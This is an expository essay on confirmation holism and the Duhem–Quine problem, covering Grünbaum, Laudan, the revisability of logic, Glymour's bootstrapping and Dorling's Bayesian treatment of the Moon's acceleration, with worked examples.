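| Falsification | Experiments refute groups, not single statements. | Prediction | To predict an observation is to imply it logically. |
| Underdetermination of falsification | A failed prediction does not show which member of the group is false. | Falsification | None beyond ordinary logic |
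| Revision | Experience can lead people to revise any belief. | Underdetermination of falsification | Every belief belongs to some such group, and for each there is a replacement that restores agreement with observation. |
| Values | Preferences help to decide whether evidence confirms or refutes a statement. | Confirmation and falsification, for very large groups whose members have no separate support | Where evidence leaves a choice open, people settle it by preference. |

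Morrison notes that most theories of confirmation reject the premise behind the confirmation claim, even though it sounds natural. The heated rod experiment suggests why. Four statements together imply that the pointer will move. When it moves, a pupil who doubted that metals expand has more reason to believe that they do. But the same pupil may already have been certain that the rod was metal, and a belief that is already certain cannot gain support. The pupil's verdict about metals does depend on the other three beliefs, as a holist can reply, but it is still a verdict about one statement.

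The falsification claim requires a model's predictions to follow from it logically, and many do not. A forecaster who gives a 70 per cent chance of rain has not made a mistake if the day stays dry. Bayesians, who measure support by probabilities, generally treat scientific predictions this way. They can accept that the forecaster needs a whole group of assumptions to arrive at 70 per cent, but they think a dry day makes the group less probable without refuting it.

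The step to revision is the least secure. Any member of a failed group of statements might be the false one, but it doesn't follow that scientists could save the rest by replacing whichever member they liked. Similarly, a detective who knows that one of six guests stole a necklace may suspect any of them, but there may not be a story of the theft for each guest that fits all the facts. The claim about revision also covers every belief anyone holds, while the previous claim covers only the statements in one failed group. Morrison cites a complaint by Michael Resnik and Nicoletta Orlandi that philosophers who take this step mistake a point about deduction for one about deliberation.

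Values have sometimes influenced how scientists read a result. One of Morrison's examples is Lysenkoism, the Soviet-backed doctrine that organisms pass on characteristics they acquire during life. This does not show that values must play such a part, or that they should. "Values" is also a broad word. A liking for simple theories and loyalty to a government both go beyond the observations, but Quine's main reasons for choosing a theory were its simplicity and how little it disturbs existing beliefs, not politics. Morrison adds that, in one common argument from holism to values, values are needed only to solve a problem that holism might create. They would then not be part of holism itself.

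### How large is the group?

Each of these claims can have a wide or a moderate *scope*. On the wide reading, which Morrison calls "global", the group is everything in current science. On the moderate reading, it is something smaller, such as one theory or a few together. Duhem wrote that a physicist who makes a prediction uses "a whole group of theories accepted by him as beyond dispute", which Morrison takes to be a restricted group.

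Quine's more ambitious conclusions depend on the wide reading. For example, showing that experience could lead people to give up "all sisters are siblings" requires assuming that this sentence belongs to a group that observations can test, and on the moderate reading it may not.

Morrison challenges moderate holists to explain why evidence should bear on groups of statements at all if those groups are smaller than the whole of science. A possible answer, suggested by the rod example, is that the group contains whatever statements the derivation uses as premises, and these form a definite list.

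A result in logic seems at first to threaten even the moderate reading. As Morrison reports, Alan Weir argued in 1985 that the prediction claim is false if predicting means deducing in first-order logic, the standard logic of "and", "not", "all" and "some". This logic is *compact*, meaning that if a set of statements implies an observation, some finite part of the set already implies it. Roughly, this is because a proof has a finite number of lines and can use only a finite number of premises. On this argument, deducing an observation never requires the whole theory. Anyone who wants to keep the prediction claim must treat prediction as something other than deduction, and would then lose the usual argument for the falsification claim.

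In Morrison's summary, *every* finite part of the theory implies the observation, which makes the objection look stronger than it is. If that were so, "the rod is metal" would by itself imply that the pointer will move. The theorem guarantees only that *some* finite part implies the observation. The four statements about the rod are together such a part, and no three of them imply the result, so the theorem is consistent with the prediction thesis. Joining the four with "and" would make a single sentence that implies the result, but Verhaegh already allows for this trivial exception.

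The theorem does little to weaken the wide reading either. If science consisted of exactly a million statements, the theorem would allow the finite part that implied a given observation to be all million. Looking at the actual derivation is a much better way to show that a prediction needs less than the whole of science.

### Can support for a group reach its members?

When Galle found Neptune near the place Le Verrier had calculated, the success supported the assumptions behind the calculation as a group. These included Newton's law of gravitation and a distance for the new planet. One can ask whether the success also supported each assumption individually.

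Morrison calls one view *non-distributivism*: it makes no sense to ask how much support each statement in a group has, because only the group has any. On the opposing view, *distributivism*, support belongs first to the group, but people can work out from it how much each statement has. A holist can hold either view. For example, a holist may think that an experiment taken alone supports only the group, and then use other information to divide the support among its members. Quine was not a non-distributivist, since he was content for scientists to judge single statements with the help of what he called "the technology of probability and mathematical statistics".

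The terms can mislead, because Sober (2004), in *Likelihood, Model Selection, and the Duhem-Quine Problem*, uses "distributive holism" more narrowly, for the view that evidence about a group reaches its members but must affect them all in the same way. In a later paper Weir describes a strong version, which he calls "egalitarian", in which every sentence of a confirmed theory has the same degree of confirmation. Some philosophers have used this premise to argue that numbers exist. They argue that since physicists cannot make their predictions without mathematics, a successful prediction supports the existence of numbers as much as that of electrons.

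It is hard to believe that the discovery of Neptune supported every part of Le Verrier's model equally. The orbit he calculated was too large, and it gave the right place in the sky only because it happened to run close to the real one at the time. Finding the planet there was therefore poor evidence about its distance, but much better evidence that some unseen planet was pulling on Uranus.

There is also a mathematical limit on how far the support for a whole can run ahead of the support for its parts. Boge, in *Rethinking Holism and Underdetermination*, builds an argument on it. A model can be true only if everything it implies is true. So if a model *h* implies a claim *c*, the probability of *h* given the evidence *e* cannot exceed that of *c*:

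P(*h* | *e*) ≤ P(*c* | *e*)

Suppose a doctor is considering a model of an epidemic that includes the claim that people without symptoms spread the disease. The doctor gives this claim a probability of 0.3 and the whole model 0.1. If the model's successful predictions don't raise the probability of the claim, the model's probability can never rise above 0.3, however many predictions succeed.

Boge thinks that scientists are often in this position. In his view, a model's success raises the probability of one of its parts only if no rival model without that part accounts for the evidence equally well, and he thinks such a rival usually exists. The arithmetic is correct, but the claim that such rivals usually exist is open to question. Boge bases it partly on three case studies and acknowledges that the sample is limited. Still, the argument gives the doctor something definite to check, namely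 whether a model without the claim about symptoms would have predicted the same number of cases.

### From evidence to meaning

*Meaning holism* would make the content of a model depend on someone's evidence, which it has not done so far. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* (2014) defines it as the view that the meanings of our terms are connected so that a change in the meaning of any one changes the meanings of all the others.

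One well-known argument for meaning holism is that meaning is method of confirmation, as in the verification theory, and only groups of statements have such a method, so only groups have meanings of their own. The argument leads to full meaning holism if these groups are large, but only to *molecularism* if they are moderate in size. On molecularism, the meaning of a word depends on a few others, as "kill" depends on "cause" and "die".

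Full meaning holism holds that every difference in belief brings a difference in meaning. This has the strange consequence that Wiener and Poincaré could not have disagreed about Neumann's hypothesis, because each would have meant something different by it. Defenders have replied that people's meanings are similar enough for practical purposes, or that only some beliefs matter in a given conversation. Two people with very different beliefs about sugar can both understand an offer of sugar in their coffee, because the only beliefs that matter there are that sugar is sweet and has a certain taste and texture. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that no single reply is free of problems, though a combination might work.

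Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore attacked the argument in their 1992 book *Holism: A Shopper's Guide*. They were inclined to accept holism about evidence but rejected the verification theory, so they did not have to accept the conclusion. They also argued that nobody can consistently hold both premises. *La cruzada de Fodor y Lepore contra el holismo de Quine* (Ávila Cañamares, 2002) sets out their reasoning, which depends on what Quine meant by a "statement".

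If a statement is only a string of words with no fixed meaning, people can keep it whatever they observe, because they can change what the words mean. Chemists once believed that burning things release a substance called phlogiston, and Antoine Lavoisier's experiments led them to give this up. But anyone could go on asserting "burning is the liberation of phlogiston" if the words meant that a certain cat has whiskers. If a statement is instead a string of words together with its meaning, then by the verification theory it has its evidence necessarily, since a statement with different evidence would be a different statement. Holists about evidence, however, think that people have to find out what is evidence for what, and that it could have been otherwise. Someone who accepts both views must therefore say that the same statement has its evidence both necessarily and not necessarily.

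Ávila Cañamares replies that the second half of this dilemma assumes that a single statement has a meaning of its own, which Quine denied. The verification theory connects meaning with evidence but leaves open whether the unit of meaning is a word, a sentence or a theory. If evidence bears on theories, then meaning belongs to theories too, and the contradiction disappears. Harrell (1996) also defends Quine in *Confirmation holism and semantic holism*, with a shorter argument that does not use "statement" in two senses.

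The reply shows that the two premises are consistent, but not that the verification theory is true. Ávila Cañamares acknowledges this and says that Fodor and Lepore would have to take on Quine's account of how people learn language, which contains his main arguments. But there is a simpler reason to doubt the theory. In 1846 the evidence for a planet beyond Uranus was a set of errors in a table and a point of light seen from Berlin, and in 1989 a spacecraft flew past the planet. If a new method of confirmation brings a new meaning, the spacecraft confirmed only something similar to what Adams had claimed.

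There may be other ways to argue from holism about evidence to holism about meaning. Fuller (2020), in *Confirmation and Meaning Holism Revisited*, examines a newer argument whose premises many philosophers accept. He finds a weakness that he thinks is general, which is the difficulty of drawing conclusions about ordinary thought and language from claims about how science works. So for now, someone can accept that evidence bears on groups of statements and still think that a single model has content of its own.

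### Three models judged from a desk

An engineer models a town's daily water needs by assuming that 12,000 households use 300 litres each, and writes down a total of 4.6 million litres. A colleague checks the multiplication and gets 3.6 million. The colleague can tell without visiting the town that the engineer's total does not follow from the assumptions. Quine would add that arithmetic is also open to revision in principle, but as long as the two engineers share the same arithmetic, no observation can make the total follow from those assumptions.

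Still, the colleague has not shown that 4.6 million is the wrong amount. The model leaves out leaks, and the town's pipes may leak a million litres a day. If so, the engineer has reached the right figure by accident, and anyone could find that out only by measuring.

A physicist imagines a world in which gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square, so that doubling the distance makes the pull eight times weaker. This model is consistent and has no arithmetical mistakes, and the physicist can work out much of what would happen in such a world. A planet could move round its star in a circle, but a slight push inwards would send it spiralling into the star. None of this requires an observation, because the physicist is asking only what follows from the assumptions.

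If the physicist is describing an imaginary world, there is nothing for the model to be close to, so the question of support does not arise. If the physicist offers it as a model of our own solar system, existing evidence counts heavily against it, since the planets have kept to their orbits through a great many slight pushes. If it is meant to describe a region nobody has observed, its consistency is hardly a reason to believe it, because a model with the ordinary law of gravity is also consistent, and the two cannot both be right about that region.

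A reader can find errors in a map of an island they have never heard of. One such map gives the straight-line distance from the harbour to the church as 10 kilometres, from the church to the lighthouse as 10, and from the harbour to the lighthouse as 25. These figures cannot all be right, because the route through the church would be 20 kilometres, which is shorter than the straight line. The map also shows a river flowing from a height of 100 metres up to 200. That must be wrong too, but to reject it the reader relies on past observations of water, though not on any new ones.

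Even after the mapmaker corrects both errors, the map may show the church in the wrong place, or the island may not exist, and nobody can discover either from the map alone. Going to look will help, but it relies on auxiliary assumptions. A visitor who follows the map from the harbour and finds no church may have a bad map or may have landed at the wrong harbour.

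## Whether any statement can be kept whatever is observed

The visitor who finds no church could still defend the map by saying that they had landed at the wrong harbour. If the people there insisted that it was the right one, the visitor could say that those people were joking. In "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" Quine claimed that a defence of this kind is always possible. "Any statement can be held true come what may", he wrote, if people change their other beliefs drastically enough. If he meant that it is always reasonable to keep a statement, no observation could give anyone a good reason to abandon a model.

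Duhem held only that logic does not show which statement is false after a failed prediction. Quine added that any statement can be kept, whatever is observed. Munro (1975), in *The Philosophical Significance of Quine's D-Thesis*, treats these claims as independent, so a critic can accept Duhem's and reject Quine's.

### Grünbaum's objection

In a series of papers from 1960 onwards, the philosopher of science Adolf Grünbaum examined whether a hypothesis can be kept whatever is observed. Let H be the hypothesis that someone wants to keep, A the auxiliary assumptions, O the predicted observation, and O′ what people observe instead. By Duhem's argument, the failure of O shows only that H and A are not both true.

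To keep H as part of an explanation of what happened, its defender needs a new set of auxiliary assumptions, A′, for which this is true:

If H and A′, then O′.

The failed prediction does not guarantee that any such A′ exists, so anyone who wants to keep the statement has to find one in each case. Grünbaum called the belief that one always exists "an unempirical dogma or article of faith", wording close to Quine's own description of the analytic–synthetic distinction.

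For Uranus, H was Newton's law of gravitation, A included the assumption that there were seven planets, and O′ was the planet's observed path. Adams and Le Verrier found an A′ that included an eighth planet. They had to calculate where that planet would be, and it was logically possible that no single planet would fit O′.

Some choices of A′ are always available, but they are useless. An astronomer could let A′ be O′, "Uranus is where we saw it". The observation then follows whether or not Newton's law is true. Requiring that H be needed for the derivation rules this out, but the astronomer could then choose "If Newton's law is true, Uranus is where we saw it". Together with Newton's law, this implies the observation, though nobody would accept it as an explanation. Munro reports that Philip Quinn, a student of Grünbaum's, tried to exclude such cases by requiring a stricter connection between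 premises and conclusion than ordinary logic does. Grünbaum admitted that he could not give a complete test for when an A′ is non-trivial. Another critic, J. W. Swanson, showed how to construct infinitely many sets A′, as complicated as one likes, but these are only formulas that someone would still have to interpret as claims about planets.

Grünbaum also tried to refute Quine's claim with an example from geometry. Physicists can measure a region of space with rods to find out whether its geometry is Euclidean. If they dislike the answer, they can usually say that heat or some other influence distorted the rods. Grünbaum described a region in which two rods of different materials, once they match in one place, match everywhere. He argued that the region must then be free of distorting influences, so the physicists can blame only their hypothesis about its geometry. Munro doubts that they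 could establish this without relying on further theory. That doubt seems right, because an influence that stretched every material equally would leave the rods matching. The example therefore fails to refute Quine, but he still needed an argument that a suitable A′ always exists, and he had none.

The objection does not affect the falsification thesis, however, because H may be true even if nobody can use it to explain O′. Verhaegh mistakenly presents the objection as though a physicist could deduce that H is false if no suitable A′ existed. The motorcycle owner who blames the doubtful new plug, for example, can reasonably keep the original idea that the old plug was worn out, even though that idea plays no part in explaining why the engine is silent. Grünbaum's requirement suits Newton's law, which astronomers wanted to go on using to explain the motion of Uranus, but it is too strict to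 apply to every case in which someone keeps a belief after a failed prediction.

### Buttermilk and Quine's letter

Grünbaum granted that people can always keep a sentence by changing what its words mean. Suppose someone claims "Ordinary buttermilk is highly toxic to humans", and people then drink buttermilk and stay well. The claimant can announce that "ordinary buttermilk" will now mean what everyone else calls arsenic. The sentence is then true, but only because it makes a different claim. Grünbaum therefore argued that Quine's claim that any statement can be kept is too obvious to be worth making if people may change the meanings of their words, and that nothing guarantees it is true if they may not.

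In a letter to Grünbaum dated 1 June 1962, Quine called the argument that his thesis is untenable if taken non-trivially "persuasive", and wrote that "the thesis as I have used it is probably trivial". He added that he did not mind "the trivial extreme of sustaining a law by changing a meaning", because he was questioning the division between meaning and fact. Verhaegh believes Quine had always held this view. In a logic textbook of 1950, a year before "Two Dogmas", Quine suggested that some revisions are better described as giving new meanings to old words.

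Quine's doubt about the division has some merit. Nineteenth-century chemists commonly thought of atoms as indivisible. When physicists found that atoms contain electrons, they kept the word "atom" but stopped calling atoms indivisible. One could say that they had learned something new about atoms or that they had changed what "atom" means, and it is hard to see what would settle which description is right.

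But we can see what is wrong with the defence of the buttermilk claim without settling that question. Before the change of meaning, the claimant's beliefs implied the observation categorical "Whenever people drink from this carton, they fall ill." After the change, they no longer imply it. The claimant has kept the words but given up the prediction, which tells anyone who was wondering whether to drink the buttermilk what they wanted to know. Quine's own account of observation is enough to show this, without a sharp line between meaning and fact.

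The concession weakens Quine's case against the analytic–synthetic distinction. Analytic statements were supposed to be the ones people hold true whatever happens. Quine had argued that people can hold any statement true whatever happens, so nothing separates analytic statements from the rest. A defender of the distinction can now reply that people can keep "buttermilk is toxic" only by changing its meaning, whereas they can keep "no bachelor is married" without doing so. Quine would say that this reply assumes the division he was questioning. It does, but his claim still can't serve as an independent argument against the division, because only someone who already rejects the division will agree that a person who keeps "buttermilk is toxic" has kept the same statement.

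### What logic permits and what it is reasonable to believe

The philosopher Larry Laudan thought that Quine's claim that any statement can be held true had done a good deal of harm. In *Demystifying Underdetermination*, he asks what "can" means here. If it means that people are able to cling to a belief against all the evidence, the claim is true but uninteresting. To matter for science, it has to mean that doing so would be *rational*, and Laudan finds no argument for this in "Two Dogmas". Quine mentioned that people could plead hallucination or change the laws of logic, but he did not show that either would ever be reasonable.

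Laudan separates four relations that a theory can have to the evidence. The theory may be logically compatible with it, imply it, explain it or be supported by it. One of these relations can easily hold without another. For example, every statement implies itself, but none explains itself.

After any failed prediction, people can make a statement compatible with the observations again by dropping the auxiliary assumptions that led to the prediction, without replacing them. Astronomers could have made Newton's law compatible with the path of Uranus by declining to assume anything about how many planets there are. But they would then have been unable to predict where Uranus, or any other planet, would be next month. The law would also have lost most of the support it had gained from successful predictions, since those had relied on the same assumptions. Gillies accepts that Quine's claim is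 true "from a purely logical point of view", and this is correct if the claim is about compatibility.

Implying the evidence is harder, but it isn't enough for support. Le Verrier's proposed planet Vulcan would have explained the movement of Mercury's perihelion, so at least in theory it met Grünbaum's demand for a non-trivial A′. But nobody confirmed that Vulcan existed.

Laudan also uses probabilities to make the point. If a theory T implies the evidence *e*, then its probability once *e* is known is

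P(T | *e*) = P(T) / P(*e*).

Suppose that a gardener, before looking, gives a probability of 0.5 to something having eaten the lettuces, 0.3 to the theory that rabbits have eaten them, and one in a million to the theory that fairies have. Both theories imply that the lettuces have been eaten, so when the gardener finds them eaten, both probabilities double, to 0.6 and two in a million. The rabbit theory is still 300,000 times as probable as the fairy theory. Two theories can therefore imply the same evidence without being equally believable, though this example will not persuade somebody who thought fairies likely to begin with.

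### How radical conclusions go wrong

Laudan mainly criticised writers who drew much larger conclusions. The sociologist H. M. Collins, for instance, wrote that "the natural world in no way constrains what is believed to be". Laudan argues that such conclusions depend on what he calls the *egalitarian thesis*, that the evidence supports all rival theories equally. If that were true, the evidence would support a flat Earth as strongly as a round one.

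People can easily mistake two weaker claims for it. One is a fact of logic, that for any finite body of evidence, indefinitely many conflicting theories imply it. The other is the *non-uniqueness thesis*, that every theory has at least one rival that the evidence supports equally well. In his 1960 book *Word and Object*, Quine thought it likely that "countless alternative theories would be tied for first place". Even if so, the evidence could still support other theories less well, such as the theory that the Earth is flat. Laudan returned with Jarrett Leplin to the separate dispute over whether every theory has even one equally supported rival.

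Laudan cites the philosopher Mary Hesse as an example of someone who moves from a claim about what data imply to a claim about how well data support a theory. Hesse wrote that data never logically determine a theory, and that there are "consequently" always other theories that fit the data "more or less adequately". The second claim does not follow from the first. A detective may be unable to deduce who stole the necklace and still have much better evidence against one guest than against the others.

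A holist might object that Laudan compares single theories, while only whole systems of theories can be tested against evidence. Laudan answers that his argument applies equally to systems. Perhaps the belief that the Earth is flat fits into some system of beliefs compatible with everything anyone has seen from a ship or an aeroplane. Nobody has shown that this system would be as well supported as the one that includes the belief that the Earth is round.

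Laudan is right about the argument, but his case for holding Quine responsible for it is weaker. He concedes that Quine would probably not have accepted the egalitarian thesis if asked directly. Verhaegh, answering a related criticism, says that Quine was making a point only about logic. Quine wrote that after a failed prediction "we do not have to retract the hypothesis in question", which does not imply that keeping it would be wise. He judged that by his maxims of simplicity and least disturbance. In 1975 he also rejected the idea that all statements in a theory have equal status, and wrote of a "strong presumption in favor of the observation statements".

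Philosophers still disagree about whether the maxims give a reason to think that a theory is true. Laudan thinks that they are only about convenience, and quotes the philosopher Imre Lakatos on Quine's pragmatic idea of rationality: "I find it irrational to call this 'rational'". This is too harsh on the maxim of least disturbance. An astronomer in the 1840s who blamed the telescopes for the errors in the position of Uranus would have had to explain why the same telescopes gave the right positions for Jupiter and Saturn. An astronomer who followed the maxim would have respected the evidence about Jupiter and Saturn, as well as saving trouble. It is much less obvious why a simpler theory should be more likely to be true.

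People can still criticise a model rationally, even though they cannot refute it by logic alone. Its defender has to change something, and the critic can question that change. If the defender adds an assumption, the critic can look for independent evidence of it, as astronomers did for Neptune and Vulcan. If the defender drops one, the critic can count the predictions that the model no longer makes. The quality of a defence also depends on its timing. It was sensible to look for Vulcan in 1860, after the same method had found Neptune, but stubborn to believe in it in 1920. The visitor who blames the harbour can ask a few more people its name, and should start to doubt the map if they all give the name printed there.

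### Can people revise logic?

All of this criticism uses logic, which Quine also regarded as open to revision. His example in 1951 was the *law of excluded middle*, which says that every statement is either true or not true. Some people had proposed giving it up to simplify quantum mechanics. Gillies thinks this "quantum logic" has not been very successful at resolving the paradoxes of quantum mechanics, but he sees no reason in principle why a similar change could not work elsewhere.

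Duhem disagreed. He thought that Aristotle had set out the laws of deduction for all time, and he was just as sure about Euclid's geometry. He argued that the reindeer hunters of prehistoric France knew enough to establish Euclid's postulate about parallel lines, because they could draw reindeer of the same shape in different sizes, and the postulate follows if figures can differ in size but not in shape. Duhem published this in 1915, the same year that Einstein abandoned Euclidean geometry as a description of physical space in his general theory of relativity. By then Gottlob Frege and others had also replaced Aristotle's logic with a more powerful one, and the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer had rejected the law of excluded middle. Duhem's confidence was therefore poor evidence that nobody would ever change these principles.

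Grünbaum thought that revising logic to save a hypothesis only changes the meaning of words, as in the buttermilk example. If someone adopts a logic with three truth values instead of two, the word "true" no longer means what it did. Quine seemed to agree in 1970, when he wrote that a person who tries to deny the law of non-contradiction, which says that a statement and its denial are not both true, only "changes the subject". He argued from translation. Suppose that a linguist has translated two words of an unfamiliar language as "and" and "not", and then finds that its speakers accept sentences that come out as "p and not p". The linguist should conclude that the translation is wrong, not that the speakers believe contradictions. Similarly, if a neighbour says that it is both raining and not raining, we assume they mean that it is drizzling.

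Several commentators have read Quine as holding two incompatible views, one that allows logic to be revised and one that does not. Verhaegh argues that Quine's view is consistent. The linguist's rule is to avoid attributing obvious mistakes to people, and it applies to obvious facts as much as to logic. If a neighbour said that there were no trees in a forest, we would also wonder what they meant by "tree". So the rule shows that the laws of logic are obvious, but not that they are permanent, because obviousness, as Quine wrote in 1990, "resists change but does not preclude it".

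In *Pursuit of Truth*, Quine also explained why scientists never respond to a failed prediction by deleting a logical truth. Suppose that a teacher's beliefs about the heated rod include "either it is raining or it is not". If the teacher deleted that sentence, the other beliefs would still imply the false prediction. They would also still imply the deleted sentence, since it follows from anything under the teacher's rules of inference. For the deletion to make a difference, the teacher would have to change those rules, which would affect every other subject that uses them.

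The philosopher Jerrold Katz argued in the 1990s that allowing the law of non-contradiction to be revised leads to a paradox. On Quine's account, people revise their beliefs because they conflict with experience. Such a conflict is a reason for revision only if the beliefs and the report of the experience cannot all be true, which assumes the law of non-contradiction. An argument for giving up that law would therefore have the law among its premises. If its conclusion were true, that premise would be false and the argument unsound. Katz raised a similar problem about the principle that any statement is open to revision, because the principle would have to apply to itself.

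Mark Colyvan replied in *Naturalism and the Paradox of Revisability* (2006) that using the principle to revise itself is odd but not paradoxical. If a club can change any of its rules by a two-thirds vote, it can use such a vote to replace the two-thirds rule with a simple-majority rule. The vote is valid under the old rule even though it ends that rule, so a principle of revision can apply to itself without contradiction.

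It does less to answer Katz about non-contradiction. A club's rules are valid because the members adopted them, but adopting a law of logic does not make it true. People who gave up the law of non-contradiction because their beliefs contradicted one another would also have given up their reason for the change. Something else might make them stop believing the law, but it is hard to see how anyone could argue them out of it. Katz's difficulty therefore counts against Quine's claim that every statement is open to rational revision, but only for the few principles that every argument relies on. The law of excluded middle is not one of them, since Brouwer's followers do mathematics without it and can argue against it without using it.

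## Whether evidence can count for or against one part of a model

People often blame single parts of their models. Adams treated the errors in the predicted position of Uranus as evidence about the number of planets and not about the law of gravitation, and he was right. He could not have deduced this, but deduction is not the only way to reason from evidence. Philosophers have since proposed several methods for working out how a result bears on one statement in a group. The methods differ mainly in what people must accept to use them.

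### Using one part of a theory to test another

Scientists often use one part of a theory to calculate a quantity that nobody can observe directly, and then check whether the result agrees with another part of the same theory. The philosopher Clark Glymour developed this idea, known as *bootstrapping*, in his 1980 book *Theory and Evidence*. On his account, evidence confirms a hypothesis only relative to a theory. A review of the book explains that the theory and the evidence together must imply an instance of the hypothesis, and the theory alone must not. There must also have been other possible evidence from which the same calculation would give no such instance.

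Suppose a theory claims that a spring's stretch is proportional to the weight hanging from it, and that the weight of dry sand is proportional to its volume. A pupil can measure the spring's stretch and the volume of sand in each bag, but cannot observe the weights directly. A one-litre bag stretches the spring by 3 centimetres and a two-litre bag by 6. The claim about springs implies that the larger bag weighs twice as much, which is an instance of the claim about sand. If the larger bag had stretched the spring by 5 centimetres, the same calculation would have counted against the claim about sand. If the theory also claims that the sand came from Norway, the experiment does not test that claim, because the sand's origin cannot be calculated from the measurements.

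The pupil could also calculate in the other direction, using the claim about sand to work out the weights and so test the claim about springs. But when each test assumes the other claim, both claims could be false in ways that cancel out. If the stretch were proportional to the square of the weight, and the weight to the square root of the volume, then doubling the volume would still double the stretch. Hanging more bags of sand would not reveal the mistake, but hanging one, two and then three identical coins would, because this tests the claim about springs without assuming anything about sand. Glymour's account therefore explains why varied evidence supports a theory better than repetitions of one experiment.

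Critics soon found that the definition counted too many cases as confirmation. Glymour had at first allowed a hypothesis to help in testing itself, but *Bootstrap Confirmation Made Quantitative* reports that he gave this up under criticism from David Christensen and others. Żytkow (1986) recounts that in 1983 Christensen constructed cases that satisfied the definition although the supposed confirmation seemed highly counterintuitive. Suppose, for illustration, that a theory claims that a certain spirit loves whatever expands when heated, and nothing else, and also that the spirit loves all heated metals. A heated metal rod expands. By the first claim the spirit loves the rod, which makes the rod an instance of the second claim, but nobody would count it as evidence about spirits.

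Glymour added a condition to exclude Christensen's examples. Christensen noted in *The Irrelevance of Bootstrapping* (1990) that Glymour admitted the new version also excluded some reasonable confirmations, but preferred a formal theory of confirmation to be "narrow minded" rather than "gullible". The underlying problem is that confirmation relative to a theory is no more reliable than the parts of the theory used in the calculation. For instance, a pupil has good independent reasons to trust springs but none to believe claims about the spirit's affections.

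Glymour also thought that Bayesian accounts of evidence were too liberal. Rosenkrantz replied with a Bayesian reconstruction of bootstrapping, and found it ironic that this was much stricter than a version based on counting instances. Bootstrapping can connect evidence with one part of a theory, but it doesn't clearly settle which part to blame when a prediction fails. According to *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes* (Mayo 1996), the philosopher John Earman argued that it seems to have no way of doing so.

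### Dividing the blame with probabilities

The best-known attempt to divide the blame is a Bayesian one that Jon Dorling published in 1979. It concerns the Moon, which seemed to be slowly speeding up in its orbit over the centuries. Pierre-Simon Laplace calculated that Newton's theory accounted for the effect, and astronomers celebrated this as a triumph for the theory. Adams, who had predicted Neptune, later found a mistake in Laplace's mathematics. The observations now conflicted with the prediction, but astronomers regarded this as only a minor embarrassment for Newton. Dorling (1982) points out in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem* that the same data had counted heavily for the theory and then hardly at all against it. He wanted to show that this apparent prejudice could be rational.

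Let T be Newton's theory, and let A be the auxiliary assumption that neither tidal friction nor anything else was changing the Earth's rotation enough to matter. Astronomers measured time by the Earth's rotation, so if the rotation was slowing down, the Moon would appear to speed up. Let *e* be the Moon's observed speeding up, which is impossible if T and A are both true.

Suppose an astronomer initially gives T a probability of 0.9 and A a probability of 0.6, and regards them as independent, so that learning whether one is true would not change the probability of the other. The astronomer can then multiply these probabilities to get the probability of each combination. Suppose also that *e* has a probability of 0.05 if only T is true, 0.01 if only A is true and 0.05 if neither is. The last column shows each combination's probability multiplied by the probability of *e* if that combination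 is true.

| Combination | Probability before *e* | Probability of *e* | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| T and A both true | 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 | 0 | 0 |
| Only T true | 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.018 |
| Only A true | 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.0006 |
| Neither true | 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.002 |

The products add up to 0.0206, which is how probable *e* was before anyone observed it. To find the new probability of T, the astronomer adds the products for the combinations in which T is true and divides by this total, and then does the same for A:

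P(T | *e*) = (0 + 0.018) / 0.0206 ≈ 0.87

P(A | *e*) = (0 + 0.0006) / 0.0206 ≈ 0.03

The probability of T has fallen from 0.9 to 0.87, and that of A from 0.6 to 0.03. The observation ruled out the combination the astronomer had thought most likely. Most of the remaining probability belongs to the combination in which Newton's theory is true and something is changing the Earth's rotation.

Dorling's own figures are more extreme, because he made *e* fifty times less probable if A was true and T false than in the two cases where A was false (0.001 against 0.05). This leaves T with a probability of 0.897 and lowers that of A to 0.003. He chose the smaller figure on physical grounds. Most serious rivals to Newton's theory also had laws of motion that work equally well forwards and backwards in time, and under such laws the Moon should not speed up in the long run. Laplace had shown that a rival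 in which gravity travels at a finite speed would make the Moon speed up, but by far too much unless that speed was enormous. Dorling therefore estimated that only about 2 per cent of astronomers' belief in rivals to Newton's theory went to those that could explain the Moon's acceleration if A was true.

In 1982 Dorling concluded that this estimate mattered much more than the initial probabilities of T and A. Even if the astronomer begins with T at 0.6 and the auxiliary assumption A at 0.9, on Dorling's figures A falls to 0.07 and T only to 0.56. He thought this would surprise most philosophers, who tend to assume that when a group of hypotheses is refuted, the least probable one loses the most credibility.

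A failed prediction can also count mainly against the theory. Karl Marx predicted that workers' living standards would fall under capitalism, and they rose. Dorling argued that Marx could not save his theory by blaming an auxiliary assumption, because nearly every rival theory had led people to expect a rise. In the earlier table, with T at 0.9 and A at 0.6, giving *e* a probability of 1 whenever T is false lowers T to 0.15 and A only to 0.51. How much a failed prediction counts against a theory therefore depends a great deal on whether its rivals would have predicted the result any better.

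### Whose probabilities?

Mayo calls Dorling's calculation a "homework problem" of finding probabilities that lead to the verdict scientists actually reached. Another astronomer who swapped the figures Dorling gave T and A would blame Newton's theory, and Bayes's theorem would not show which astronomer was mistaken. Sober similarly objects in *Likelihood, Model Selection, and the Duhem-Quine Problem* that if the probabilities are only degrees of belief, the calculation gives nobody a reason to blame one statement more than the other unless they already share those beliefs.

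Dorling's calculation partly answers this objection, because it shows that exchanging the initial probabilities alone does not reverse his verdict. The second astronomer would also have to believe that plenty of rivals to Newton could explain the Moon's motion, and Dorling gave reasons from physics against that. But this answer relies heavily on his estimate of 2 per cent. The table above in effect uses 20 per cent, since 0.01 is a fifth of 0.05. With that figure, an astronomer who begins with T at 0.6 and A at 0.9 ends with T at 0.35 and A at 0.42, which settles very little. Nobody surveyed astronomers' opinions about the rivals, so it is hard to say how much confidence the 2 per cent estimate deserves.

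Mayo instead asks which tests each assumption has passed. A hypothesis passes a *severe test* if it passes a test that it would very probably have failed had it been false. If A has never passed such a test, the failed prediction gives no good reason to blame T, because an error in A might be responsible. But the failed prediction does not show that A is false either. To conclude that the tides were responsible, astronomers would need a separate test that could have shown otherwise. Mayo thinks that a probability of 0.003 for A does not distinguish between having no grounds to trust A and having good grounds to reject it.

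This is sensible advice for an astronomer who can do more research, and it describes how scientists usually argue. It is less helpful to someone who has to decide now. That person may reasonably think an untested assumption is more likely to be wrong, which is a judgement of probability even if nobody attaches a number to it.

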